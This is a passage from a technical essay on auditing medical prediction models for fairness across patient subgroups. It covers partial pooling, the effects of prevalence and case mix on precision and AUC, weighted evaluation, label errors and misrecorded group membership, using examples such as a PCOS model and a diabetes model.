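*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) presents a related method, SSME, which uses the scores of several models. On intensive-care data from MIMIC-IV, it reduced the error of subgroup estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using confirmed outcomes alone. SSME estimates how likely the outcome is for each combination of scores and applies those probabilities to the patients in each group. If the same scores meant a higher risk in one group than in another, the estimates could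 miss this difference, which an audit should find.

### Synthetic patients

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generative model on the real test set, have it produce many artificial patients from the small group, and test the clinical model on them. The generator learns how traits and outcomes are related in the whole test set and applies this to groups with few members. They report more accurate estimates for minority groups than from real test data alone.

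The number of artificial patients does not indicate how strong the evidence is. Ten thousand synthetic women under 25 would still derive from 13 real ones and from whatever the generator had learned from older women. This is in effect partial pooling, but readers can't see or question the weight given to the older women's data. To measure uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues trained several generators and compared their results. They found good coverage, but all the generators were trained on the same test set, so an unlucky sample of 13 would affect them all.

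### Tests that borrow little

By default, the Bayesian test that Ferrara and colleagues use for small groups does almost no pooling. Its flat prior adds two imaginary patients, one flagged and one unflagged, to each of the two groups being compared. The PCOS model flagged 7 of the 13 women under 25, or 54%. The prior changes this to 8 of 15, or 53%, which pulls the estimate towards 50% rather than towards the 21% of older women whom the model flagged. The interval for the difference in flagging rates runs from roughly 6 to 57 points, so one would conclude from the test that the model flags younger women more often. This wouldn't show that the model is less accurate for them, and PCOS was also more common among the younger women in this test set.

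Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model flags only 10% of patients, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that the model flags the group too rarely, even if it flags no one in it. An auditor can put earlier results into the prior, which would make the test a form of partial pooling.

Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, use another group's data to estimate only the random variation in a small group's accuracy. They audited a model that detects cardiovascular disease on lung scans, with 371 test scans from Black patients and many more from white patients. They drew 10,000 random samples of 371 scans from the white patients, and the model's accuracy on these samples averaged 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Accuracy for Black patients was 82.5%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.076. The usual two-sided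 value would be about 0.15.

Their version for ROC curves is much less reliable. It compares the Black patients' scans with each of the random samples and counts the significant results as if the comparisons were independent, although they all use the same 371 scans. For AUCs of 0.868 and 0.846, it gives a p-value below one in a trillion, even though the standard error of the AUC for Black patients alone is about 0.03, larger than the 0.022 difference.

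### When pooling hides the failure

An audit is meant to find groups in which the model fails, but partial pooling makes those groups look more like the rest. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards showing less disparity and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness.

The bias from pooling can be large. Suppose the PCOS model's true accuracy for women under 25 was 60%. With samples of 13 women and a prior equivalent to 20 patients at 88% accuracy, the pooled estimate would average 77%. Its 95% interval would include the true value in only about 43% of samples.

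The main argument for pooling is that most groups aren't like this. If the true accuracy for women under 25 were 88%, the raw estimate would typically be off by 9 points and the pooled one by 3.5. Pooling gives the smaller typical error when the true accuracy is between about 68% and 96%. It does worse when the model's accuracy for the group is about 20 points or more below the average, and those are the model failures that matter most.

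Pooling can still make a failing group easier to find. Wolbers and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 patients with 25 overlapping subgroups, in which a drug had no effect in one subgroup but worked in the others. The failing subgroup had the worst raw estimate in 51% of trials and the worst pooled estimate in 63% to 67%. Pooling made the failing subgroup look better than it was, but it moved the noisy results of smaller subgroups even closer to the average, so fewer of them looked worst by chance.

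That simulation favors pooling because the failing subgroup included 30% of the patients. If the failing group were small, pooling could rank other groups as worse. For example, if a model is right about 6 of 10 patients in one group and 75 of 100 in another, the first group looks worse before pooling. With the same prior as before, the pooled estimates are 79% and 77%, so the second group looks worse. This reversal is an improvement if the first group's low accuracy was due to chance, but it is a serious mistake if the model really does perform worse for that group.

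In the simulation, the pooled 95% intervals included the failing subgroup's true effect in only 73% to 93% of trials, compared with 95% for the raw intervals. But a real auditor doesn't know which group is failing and tends to look at the one with the worst result. For that group, the raw intervals included the true effect in only 81% of trials, and the pooled ones in 89% to 93%.

Some priors pull small differences strongly towards zero but large ones much less, so an exceptional group's estimate keeps most of its difference. One example is the regularized horseshoe, which Wolbers and colleagues use. In their simulation, it found the failing subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a bell-curve prior in the same kind of model. A group still needs enough data to show that it is an exception, and the smallest groups have too little.

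### Reporting both figures

Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing pooled estimates next to the usual ones. Here is how that would look for the PCOS audit, with a prior equivalent to 20 patients at 88%.

| Age | Correct | Raw accuracy (Wilson interval) | Pooled accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 9 of 13 | 69% (42% to 87%) | 81% (66% to 92%) |
| 25–35 | 60 of 66 | 91% (82% to 96%) | 90% (83% to 96%) |
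| Over 35 | 26 of 29 | 90% (74% to 96%) | 89% (79% to 96%) |

Where the two figures agree, the prior hardly matters. For women under 25 they differ by 11 points, which shows that the pooled figure depends mostly on data from older women. The pooled intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if the prior were known, although its centre comes from the same 108 women.

An auditor can't use the table to calculate an interval for the gap between two pooled estimates, because the usual formula assumes the estimates are independent, and Miller and colleagues point out that pooling makes them correlated. The auditor has to calculate the gap within the pooling model.

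Reporting both figures doesn't help if the prior was unreasonable. Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the auditor has no reason to expect a particular group to do worse than the others, which is often false. The developers may have trained the model on very few patients from the group, or an earlier audit may have found a problem. For example, a radiologist who knew that the collapsed-lung detector responded to chest drains would expect it to do worse on patients without one. Pulling their results towards those of patients with drains would hide part of a real failure. The auditor should instead centre that group's prior on a lower value or leave the group out of the pooling.

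Pooled figures are also a poor basis for approving a model. If a clinic required an accuracy of 80% in every group, the model would pass for women under 25 on its pooled figure of 81%, although it was right about only 9 of 13. It would fail if the clinic used the lower limit of 66% instead, but a developer could raise that limit without testing any more women under 25. Consistent results from more groups of older women would lower the estimate of τ², which would give the prior more weight and raise the pooled figure for women under 25 further.

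## Differences in disease rate and case mix

Pooling data and recruiting more patients reduce only the part of a gap that comes from chance. If Khan and Tabassum had tested their model on a million women instead of 108, its precision would probably still have been higher for women who ate fast food than for women who didn't, because PCOS was about three times as common among the fast-food eaters.

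### How prevalence moves precision

Suppose a share π of a group has the disease, and a model has a recall of r and a false positive rate of f in that group. The model then correctly flags r × π of the group's patients and wrongly flags f × (1 − π) of them, which gives

precision = r × π/(r × π + f × (1 − π))

The relation is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of sick to healthy patients. The odds that a flagged patient is sick equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by r/f, the recall divided by the false positive rate. The PCOS model found 21 of 28 cases and flagged 6 of 80 healthy women. Its recall was therefore 75% and its false positive rate 7.5%, so a flag multiplied the odds of PCOS by ten.

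| Prevalence | Precision at 75% recall and a 7.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 6% | 39% |
| 13% | 60% |
| 26% (the PCOS test set) | 78% |
| 50% | 91% |

Among women in general, 6 to 13% have the disorder. At that prevalence, only about 40 to 60% of the women the model flagged would have it, even if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same outside the hospitals.

The next table applies the formula to the fast-food split, assuming the model had the same recall and false positive rate in both groups.

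| | No fast food | Fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Women with PCOS | 8 of 60 (13%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Recall | 6 of 8 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| False positives, observed | 5 of 52 (9.6%) | 1 of 28 (3.6%) |
| False positives, expected at 7.5% | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Precision, observed | 55% | 94% |
| Precision, expected | 61% | 88% |

The difference in prevalence alone would produce a precision gap of 27 percentage points, about 70% of the observed 39. The rest amounts to roughly one false positive falling in one group rather than the other. The two false positive rates are too uncertain to tell apart. Their Wilson intervals are 4% to 21% and 1% to 18%, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.66. The p-value of 0.027 for the precision gap was evidence against equal precision, but there was no reason to expect equal precision when the disease rates were so different.

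Khan and Tabassum suggest that fast-food eaters have clearer metabolic patterns. If so, the model should detect more of their cases or raise fewer false alarms among them. But recall was identical, and the difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance.

Equal precision would require the model to treat the groups differently. To reach 88% precision among women who didn't eat fast food, with the same recall, it would have to flag only 1.6% of the healthy ones. Prevalence also affects accuracy. With the same recall and false positive rate in both groups, accuracy would be 90% for women who didn't eat fast food and 85% for those who did, because the model is better at recognising healthy women than sick ones.

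### Unequal results from an ideal model

Recall, the false positive rate and AUC all depend on case mix, even though the first two appear not to depend on prevalence because recall uses only sick patients and the false positive rate only healthy ones. For example, a hypothetical ideal model calculates every patient's exact risk and flags anyone at 30% or above. It is used on two invented groups of 200 patients, each with 60 sick members. In the group with widely spread risks, 100 patients have a risk of 10% and 100 have a risk of 50%. In the group with a narrow range, 100 have a risk of 25% and 100 have a risk of 35%.

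| | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 35 |
| False positives | 50 | 65 |
| False negatives | 10 | 25 |
| True negatives | 90 | 75 |
| Recall | 83% | 58% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 46% |
| Precision | 50% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Every metric is worse for the group with the narrow range of risk, even though both groups have the same prevalence and the predicted risks are perfect. The sick and healthy patients in that group are too similar to each other. Only new information about the patients, such as another blood test, could improve the ranking.

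The recall gap also depends on the threshold. If a clinic lowered the threshold to 20%, the model would flag everyone in the narrow group, raising that group's recall and false positive rate to 100%. The wide group's results would not change, so an audit of recall would find a gap in the opposite direction. At a threshold of 40%, the model would flag no one in the narrow group, and recall in that group would be zero.

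Researchers who study discrimination call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain it with loans. Minority borrowers may repay more often than white borrowers because the bank demands more of them, but repayment rates can also differ when the bank holds everyone to the same standard, because each rate is an average over all borrowers, including those far above the cutoff. They found that this problem made a standard test for bias give misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Precision is the same kind of average. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

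van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, measured how far AUC can move for this reason. He simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores were exactly right, so that 25% of those with a score of 25% had the event. AUC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.93 when most were near one extreme or the other. Halving the evenly spread risks, so that they ran from 0 to 50%, reduced AUC from 0.83 to 0.72. A gap of 0.11 between two groups can therefore arise without any error in the model.

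### An age gap among 1.29 million people

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 15,685 participants in an American health survey and tested it on 1,285,783 respondents to a telephone survey. The model's eight inputs include age, body mass index and physical activity, but no blood tests.

| Age | Respondents | AUC (95% interval) |
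|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 285,445 | 0.742 (0.738 to 0.746) |
| 40–59 | 512,338 | 0.728 (0.725 to 0.731) |
| 60 and over | 488,000 | 0.607 (0.604 to 0.610) |

The difference between the youngest and oldest groups is about 50 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Pall and colleagues call it severe bias. They suggest that the model missed interactions between age and other inputs, and that older people have more complicated combinations of illnesses and report their health less accurately. They didn't test any of these explanations.

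Case mix is an alternative explanation. Age was the model's most influential input, and splitting people by age removes most of age's ability to distinguish between them. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a heart disease model whose AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age among the people tested.

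A narrow age range can't fully explain the diabetes model's lower AUC in the over-60s, because the youngest group also covers a narrow range, yet its AUC is higher than the 0.717 for all respondents. The over-60s may also be more alike in their risk. Diabetes is rare in young adults, so obesity may distinguish the few who are at risk, whereas many older people have a raised risk whatever their weight.

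Other models also have lower AUCs in older patients. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of deaths in intensive care, AUC was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or over. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports that QRISK2, a score for cardiovascular disease, has a lower AUC in medical practices with older patients. It offers two explanations: a narrower case mix, and risk factors that have different effects in older people. For diabetes, *Validation of the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) in a Central-European Population* favours a version of the second explanation, that people who outlive the average life expectancy may be unusually resistant to their risk factors, which would make those factors less predictive.

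Pall and colleagues propose separate models for younger and older people as a remedy, and this would also be the best test of the cause. If a model trained only on older people, with the same eight inputs, reached an AUC of 0.70 in new respondents over 60, the original model was at fault. If its AUC stayed near 0.61, the inputs would be the more likely limit, and a better model would need a blood test. They note that published models with blood sugar measurements exceed an AUC of 0.90.

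Some of the study's other figures are inconsistent. The p-value for the difference between men and women is 0.142, but the two confidence intervals imply a difference of more than seven standard errors. In the training survey, a recall of 76.2%, a specificity of 69.5% and a prevalence of 18.5% imply a precision of 36% by the formula above, but the table gives 43.8%. The age gap is far too large for a mistaken standard error to matter, but someone should recompute the AUCs before anyone relies on them.

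### Clinical confounders in lung cancer screening

A confounder is a factor that differs between groups and also affects the model's performance. In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) looked for confounders that could explain the performance gaps between groups in three models that estimate cancer risk. Their test set had 5,911 scans, 581 of them malignant, from an American trial of heavy smokers aged 55 to 74.

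When the researchers found a gap between two demographic groups, they picked the ten clinical factors whose frequency differed most between the groups. For each factor, they split the scans into those with it and those without it. If the gap persisted in either set, they ruled the factor out as a confounder. If the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant in both sets, they considered the factor a possible confounder.

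| Model | Gap | Possible confounder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | AUC of 0.88 for women, 0.81 for men | Height | Unfair |
| Venkadesh21 | Recall of 69% for White participants, 39% for Black participants | None found | Unfair |
| Sybil | AUC of 0.86 at a body mass index of 25 or more, 0.81 below it | Emphysema | Less ethically significant |
| PanCan2b | Specificity of 45% for people who finished high school, 36% for others | Age, size of lung nodules | Fair |

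The verdicts also depend on the kind of confounder. Age and large nodules raise the risk of cancer, so Gaur and colleagues accept them as a fair reason for more false alarms. Height has no strong link to lung cancer, so they still consider the difference between men and women unfair. They would also reject a factor that differs between groups only because of how the trial selected participants. For example, the trial required a long smoking history, which excluded many Black Americans who develop lung cancer after smoking less.

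The statistical part of the procedure is weaker, because every split leaves fewer patients, so a gap is less likely to be significant. Among participants over 61, PanCan2b's specificity was 40% for those who had finished high school and 33% for the others. The gap had shrunk only from nine percentage points to seven, but the intervals now overlapped slightly, and this counted as evidence of confounding. Only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches, so the comparison of tall men and women probably included only about 15 malignant scans from women. Splitting by one factor at a time can also miss a gap that several factors cause together.

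The evidence for the racial gap is weak too. Only 28 malignant scans came from Black participants, and the model flagged 11 of them. It flagged 3 of the 16 from participants with high blood pressure and 8 of the 12 from the others, about the same share as for White participants. Gaur and colleagues made almost 150 comparisons across models, traits and thresholds. Fisher's test on the racial gap gives a p-value below 0.01, but a Bonferroni correction would require one below 0.0004. They acknowledge that the small number of cancers limits their conclusions about race.

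### Four ways groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues work out which performance gaps to expect from an ideal model, depending on how the groups differ. They distinguish diseases that the inputs help cause, as smoking causes cancer, from diseases that cause the inputs, as an infection causes fever. Each kind has two basic cases. In the table, "no" means equality isn't guaranteed, though it could occur by coincidence. The examples are invented.

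| Case | How the groups differ | Example | Equal calibration | Equal recall and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs differ, but the same inputs carry the same risk | One group smokes more | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | The same inputs carry different risks | Smokers in one group also breathe in asbestos, which nobody recorded | No | No |
| Label shift | Prevalence differs, but the disease looks the same | Flu is more common in one town | No | Yes |
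| Presentation shift | Prevalence is the same, but the disease looks different | A heart attack causes different symptoms in women | No | No |

These answers apply to a model that isn't given the patient's group. An ideal model that is given the group has equal calibration in all four cases, but equal recall and false positive rates aren't guaranteed in any of them. Real groups often differ in two of these ways at once, and the guarantees in the last two columns then no longer hold for a model that isn't given the group. Neither model is guaranteed equal accuracy or precision in any case.

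The fast-food figures show why a better model can have less equal error rates. If the PCOS model were a single test, positive in 75% of women with the disorder and 7.5% of the others, whatever they ate, the two diet groups would differ only in how common PCOS was (label shift). A model that ignored diet would give every woman with a negative test a risk of 8.6%, but the true risk would be 4% for women who didn't eat fast food and 16% for those who did. A model that included diet would get both risks right. But at a threshold of 10% it would flag every fast-food eater, giving them a recall and a false positive rate of 100%, while the other women's rates stayed at 75% and 7.5%.

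### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues test whether a known difference explains a gap by comparing the group with a version of the whole test set weighted to resemble it. The auditor chooses a control variable, such as the diagnosis, the model's inputs or its risk score, and weights each patient in the test set by the probability that someone with the same value of that variable belongs to the group. The auditor then computes the metric with these weights and subtracts it from the group's unweighted metric. A result near zero means that the control variable can account for the gap.

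For the fast-food split, the recovered counts are enough to control for diagnosis by weighting the whole test set to match each group's mix of women with and without PCOS. Of the 28 women with PCOS, 20 ate fast food, so to match the fast-food eaters, each of the 28 gets a weight of 20/28, or 0.71. Of the 80 women without PCOS, 28 ate fast food, so each of the 80 gets 28/80, or 0.35. The 21 true positives then count as 15 and the 6 false positives as 2.1, for a weighted precision of 88%. This reduces the fast-food eaters' lead over the whole test set from 16 points to 6. Weighting the test set to match the other women reduces their shortfall from 23 points to 6. Controlling for the model's inputs would require the individual records and a second model that predicts group membership from those inputs.

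Which variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. If the model doesn't use group membership, controlling for the inputs explains the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the diagnosis explains it under label shift. In the remaining cases, only controlling for the risk score explains the gap, and only if the predictions are ideal for each group. An auditor rarely knows which case applies, but if a gap remains after controlling for all the inputs of a model that ignores group membership, the same inputs probably carry different risks in different groups.

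Pfohl and colleagues tried this on Californian census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between groups in a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, but generally not in one that predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs also improved the insurance model more than the income model, as one would expect if the relationship between the inputs and insurance coverage differed between groups.

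### How an adjustment can excuse a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues themselves point out a serious weakness of weighted evaluation, which is that under covariate shift a terrible model passes the test as easily as an ideal one. If the model doesn't use group membership, it makes the same errors for everyone with the same inputs. Weighting the whole test set to resemble the group reproduces those errors, so the difference between the group's result and the weighted result is zero.

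For example, suppose that one hospital's patients get chest drains later than another's, so fewer of their X-rays show one. A collapsed-lung detector that had learned to look for this treatment instead of the disease would miss more collapsed lungs at that hospital. An auditor who controlled for drains would find that they explained the gap, and might clear the model. Controlling for the risk score isn't safe either, because a badly fitted model can have equal calibration across groups and still treat one of them very unfairly.

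The method also fails when the groups' input values hardly overlap. Controlling for the inputs then appears to explain any gap, because each group is effectively compared with itself. An auditor therefore cannot control for all of the diabetes model's inputs, because age is one of them and no one under 40 can be matched on age with someone over 60. Controlling for only the other seven would still mix the effect of age on risk with any failure of the model.

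The weights in this method can't exceed 1, which avoids the extreme weights that make some alternatives unstable, but chance affects a small group's own figure as much as it did before weighting. A weighted comparison for the 13 women under 25 would still depend on their nine correct predictions.

### When care itself is unequal

Prevalence and case mix may result from how the health system has treated patients, but adjusting for them assumes they are facts about the patients themselves. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a model that predicts who will still be using opioids months after surgery. The researchers expected the model to do worse for Black patients, who made up fewer than 5% of the sample and often get worse pain treatment, but its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients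 and 0.86 for White patients (p = 0.004).

Black patients in the study had more varied risks than White patients and lived in more disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The researchers matched each Black patient in the test set with one or two White patients who had similar characteristics. AUC for the matched White patients was 0.88 with one match and 0.89 with two, and the difference between Black and White patients was no longer significant. However, more than half of the gap remained, and matching discards most of the White patients, which by itself makes a difference harder to detect. Case mix seems to explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

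Ladhania and colleagues argue that a high AUC in a disadvantaged group can be a bad sign. If poor care leaves some patients with very high risks, a model can easily pick them out, which raises its AUC. Patients would be better off if their risks were uniformly low, even though the AUC would be lower. The study can't show that unequal care caused the pattern, because its main measure of disadvantage describes neighbourhoods rather than individuals, but the argument applies to any group with a wider spread of risks.

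Unequal access can also affect who appears in the data. The PCOS data came from hospitals, which is probably why the disorder was so common in the data. If fast-food eaters mostly came to hospital with symptoms and other women mostly came for pregnancy care, PCOS would be more common among the fast-food eaters in the data even if diet and the disorder were unrelated. Pfohl and colleagues show that when inclusion depends on both disease and group, a model that is ideal for the patients in the data may be miscalibrated for some groups in the wider population. An auditor can't detect this from the data without knowing how patients came to be included.

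Their analysis also assumes that fairness means predicting disease as well as possible for every group, an assumption they warn against taking for granted. An auditor should therefore report both the unadjusted and adjusted gaps and explain why each control variable is a legitimate reason for a difference. The adjusted figure shows whether the model does worse for comparable patients, while the unadjusted one shows how often it is wrong for people in the group, who get the false alarms and missed diagnoses whatever the cause.

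## Errors in diagnoses and group records, and the effect of the data split

Calculations of adjusted and unadjusted gaps, and of their confidence intervals, assume that the hospital's records are correct. The intervals account for variation in which patients were sampled, but not for wrong diagnoses, patients recorded in the wrong group, or how the model would have differed if trained on other data.

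### When missed patients count as healthy

In a hypothetical group of 100 women under 25, 30 have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed only 20 of them, so the records list the other 10 as healthy. An auditor tests two models on these women. Both flag 16 of the 20 diagnosed women and 7 of the 70 healthy ones. The first model also flags 8 of the 10 undiagnosed women. The second was trained on records with the same omissions and flags only 1.

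| | First model, true | First model, by the records | Second model, true | Second model, by the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 81% | 80% | 88% |
| Precision | 77% | 52% | 71% | 67% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 19% | 10% | 10% |

The second model is more accurate when judged against the records, although it misses 13 sick women and the first misses only 6. Suppose doctors diagnose every case in older women, and both models have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in that group. In the audit, the first model would then appear to raise too many false alarms in younger women, and the second would appear to satisfy equalized odds. The first model actually treats the age groups equally, while the second misses a much larger share of sick women in the younger group than in the older one.

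Petersen (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, describes both effects and warns that labelling errors often differ between groups.

### Are women under 25 underdiagnosed?

Khan and Tabassum give underdiagnosis as a reason for auditing women under 25, but they don't consider that it could also affect the diagnoses they used to score the model. The model had three false positives among the 13 women in this group. If all three really had PCOS, accuracy would rise from 9 of 13 to 12 of 13 (92%), slightly higher than in women aged 25 to 35. But the five true negatives could also include undiagnosed cases, which would lower accuracy.

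Some evidence suggests that PCOS is underdiagnosed at this age. *Utilizing a digital cohort to understand the health burden and lifestyle characteristics* compared people who had PCOS symptoms but reported no diagnosis with people who reported one. The odds of a possibly missed diagnosis were 1.49 times as high at ages 20 to 29 as at 30 to 39, and 2.47 times as high at 18 to 19. This may not apply to the PCOS dataset, because the women in it were hospital patients with recorded follicle counts and hormone tests.

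Doctors can also diagnose PCOS too readily in young patients. *PCOS in Adolescents* cites a study that found polycystic-looking ovaries in 40% of girls two years after their first period and in 33% after four years, with no link to ovulation problems. International guidelines therefore advise against using ultrasound to diagnose it until eight years after the first period. A woman whose periods began at 13 reaches that point at 21, so the advice could apply to a few of the youngest women in the dataset. *From PCOS to PMOS* (2026), an editorial about a proposed new name for the disorder, gives a similar warning about anti-Müllerian hormone in adolescents.

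If a doctor wrongly diagnosed a healthy 20-year-old because of her follicle count, the model would probably make the same mistake, since it relies heavily on that count. The audit would then record her case as a true positive. Errors in the diagnoses could therefore make the model look either worse or better in young women. To find out which, specialists would have to re-examine the cases without seeing the model's predictions.

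### Unequal testing

Diagnoses are often missing because doctors test some patients more than others, and leaving out the untested patients doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 patients in a group have a disease, 60 with obvious signs and 40 without. A model flags 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, so its recall is 70%. Doctors test 50 of the patients with obvious signs but only 10 of the others, and the model flags 45 and 4 of these. Its recall among tested patients is therefore 49 of 60, or 82%. If doctors tested everyone in a second, identical group, the model's recall there would be 70%, and it would seem to work less well for that group. This is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that researchers on diagnostic tests have studied it since at least 1983.

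In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues tried to correct for unequal testing in records of chronic kidney disease. The disease causes no symptoms at first, but doctors can detect it early with a urine test. Among 123,460 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, the odds of having this test in a six-month period were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for people without it, and about 30% lower for women than for men.

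The correction treats each person's disease stage as hidden and infers it from test results and from how advanced the disease was at diagnosis. By this estimate, 58% of people with kidney disease had a diagnosis after five years, compared with 80% of those who also had diabetes. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then estimated what the records would show if doctors tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group. Compared with these corrected records, an ordinary prediction model underestimated risk, with 1.55 cases for every predicted case among people without diabetes and 1.13 among people with it. Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the model's inputs made no difference. Training a model on the corrected records brought both ratios to 1.01.

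That last result is weaker than it looks, because the corrected records served as both the training data and the standard of comparison. The simulations are better evidence because the truth was known. In them, the correction reduced the ratio in the under-tested group from 1.34 to 1.01, but only from 1.33 to 1.20 when the diagnostic test missed 5 to 10% of cases.

### Labels made by software

In medical imaging, the reference labels may come from another model. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, audited a model that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans. They used the Dice score, which applies the F1 formula to the points of an image. Against experts' outlines, the model scored 4.0 points lower for the youngest patients than for the oldest. Against outlines made by software, the gap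 was 5.6 points, or 40% larger.

Flawed labels can also make a gap look more certain. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, scored one model's outlines of neck bones and discs on 76 scans, first against experts' outlines and then against a second model's. None of 63 significance tests showed a difference between groups with the experts' outlines, but 11 did with the second model's. All 11 were for age, although the age gap had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6. The two models had learned partly from the same expert outlines and agreed closely, so scores within each age group varied only a quarter as much, which made even a trivial gap significant.

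Errors in the labels can also lead developers to choose the wrong threshold. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. They deliberately mislabelled 30% of the patients in one of the two dense categories, but only on images from the manufacturer that supplied 89% of the dataset. They then set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 10% on a validation set. Recall on that manufacturer's images was 90% when the validation labels were correct, but 52% when they had the same errors as the training labels. With those errors, many correct flags counted as false positives, so the threshold had to rise to keep the rate at 10%.

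The effect of labelling errors in the training data also depends on whether a model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments in which a quarter of one group's positive cases were mislabelled as negative. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when the groups were hard to distinguish, because the model could learn the correct pattern from the other group.

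### Patients in the wrong group

Group records have errors too. Staff may guess a patient's race or leave it blank, a pregnancy may be too recent to appear in the file, and people misreport how much they exercise. If such errors are random, they mix the groups and shrink the measured gap between them.

The next table assumes 1,000 sick patients, with 100 in a small group and 900 in a large one. The model's true recall is 60% for the small group and 80% for the large one. The same share of patients in each group is wrongly recorded as belonging to the other. The last column shows the recall gap if both groups had 500 patients.

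| Wrong records | Recall, small group | Recall, large group | Gap | Gap with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 points | 20 points |
| 5% | 66.4% | 79.9% | 13.5 points | 18 points |
| 10% | 70.0% | 79.8% | 9.8 points | 16 points |
| 20% | 73.8% | 79.5% | 5.6 points | 12 points |

Suppose a dataset has 100 patients in the small group and 900 in the large one, and 10% of the group records are wrong. The recorded small group then contains 90 of its own members and 90 from the large group, so the measured performance gap is about half the true gap. Adding more patients would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

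Errors that aren't random can move the gap in either direction. If staff often fail to record race for patients who arrive very ill, and those patients are the easiest to classify, excluding everyone without a recorded race removes many of the easiest cases. In a small audit, even one wrong record can change the gap substantially. In the PCOS audit, five of the women who reportedly ate no fast food were false positives. If one of them did eat it, the precision gap would fall from 39 points to 28.

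### Using probabilities of group membership

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, study audits in which data on patients' race are missing or unreliable. An auditor can estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a patient's surname and neighbourhood to calculate the probability that the patient belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Each patient then counts towards every group in proportion to these probabilities. If two sick patients have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 of being Hispanic, and the model misses only the first, the estimated miss rate for Hispanic patients is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%.

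The estimate is biased if errors in the probabilities are related to errors in the model. Let m be the overall miss rate, w the weighted estimate for the group and q the group's share of all cases. Let e₁ be the average probability minus the group's actual share among missed cases, and e₂ the same difference among detected cases. In large samples,

bias = ((1 − w) × m × e₁ − w × (1 − m) × e₂)/q

The auditor can't calculate e₁ and e₂ without knowing patients' true race, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values. For example, if m is 25%, w is 30%, and e₁ and e₂ could each be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.02, the bias for a group with 10% of the cases could be as large as 8 points. The group's true miss rate could then be anywhere from 22% to 38%, before allowing for chance. For a group with half the cases, the range would be only 28% to 32%.

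The probabilities are also least accurate for the smallest groups. BISG's AUC for telling members from non-members is above 0.9 for the four largest groups, but only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people. In most of the simulations, chance caused more error than this bias, and Wastvedt and colleagues expect the same for small groups in practice.

They applied the method to a model for osteoporosis, using 100,000 test records from women on Medicare, the American public insurance programme. The estimated false positive rates hardly changed when the probability errors were as small as those they had seen in real enrolment data. When the relative errors were 20% and perfectly correlated with the model's own errors, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. They left out Asian American and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women because they lacked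 accurate osteoporosis rates for these groups.

### Ages 24 and 25

Dividing a continuous trait into bands also loses information, even if the auditor fixes the cutoffs in advance and every age is correct. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by 3 points with each year of age, from 60% at 20 to 90% at 30, and then stays level. If women are spread evenly across ages, accuracy is 66% for those aged 20 to 24 and 86% for those aged 25 to 35. The audit would show a 20-point gap between the bands, although accuracy differs by only 3 points between women aged 24 and 25. It would also hide a 12-point difference between women aged 20 and 24, who are in the same band.

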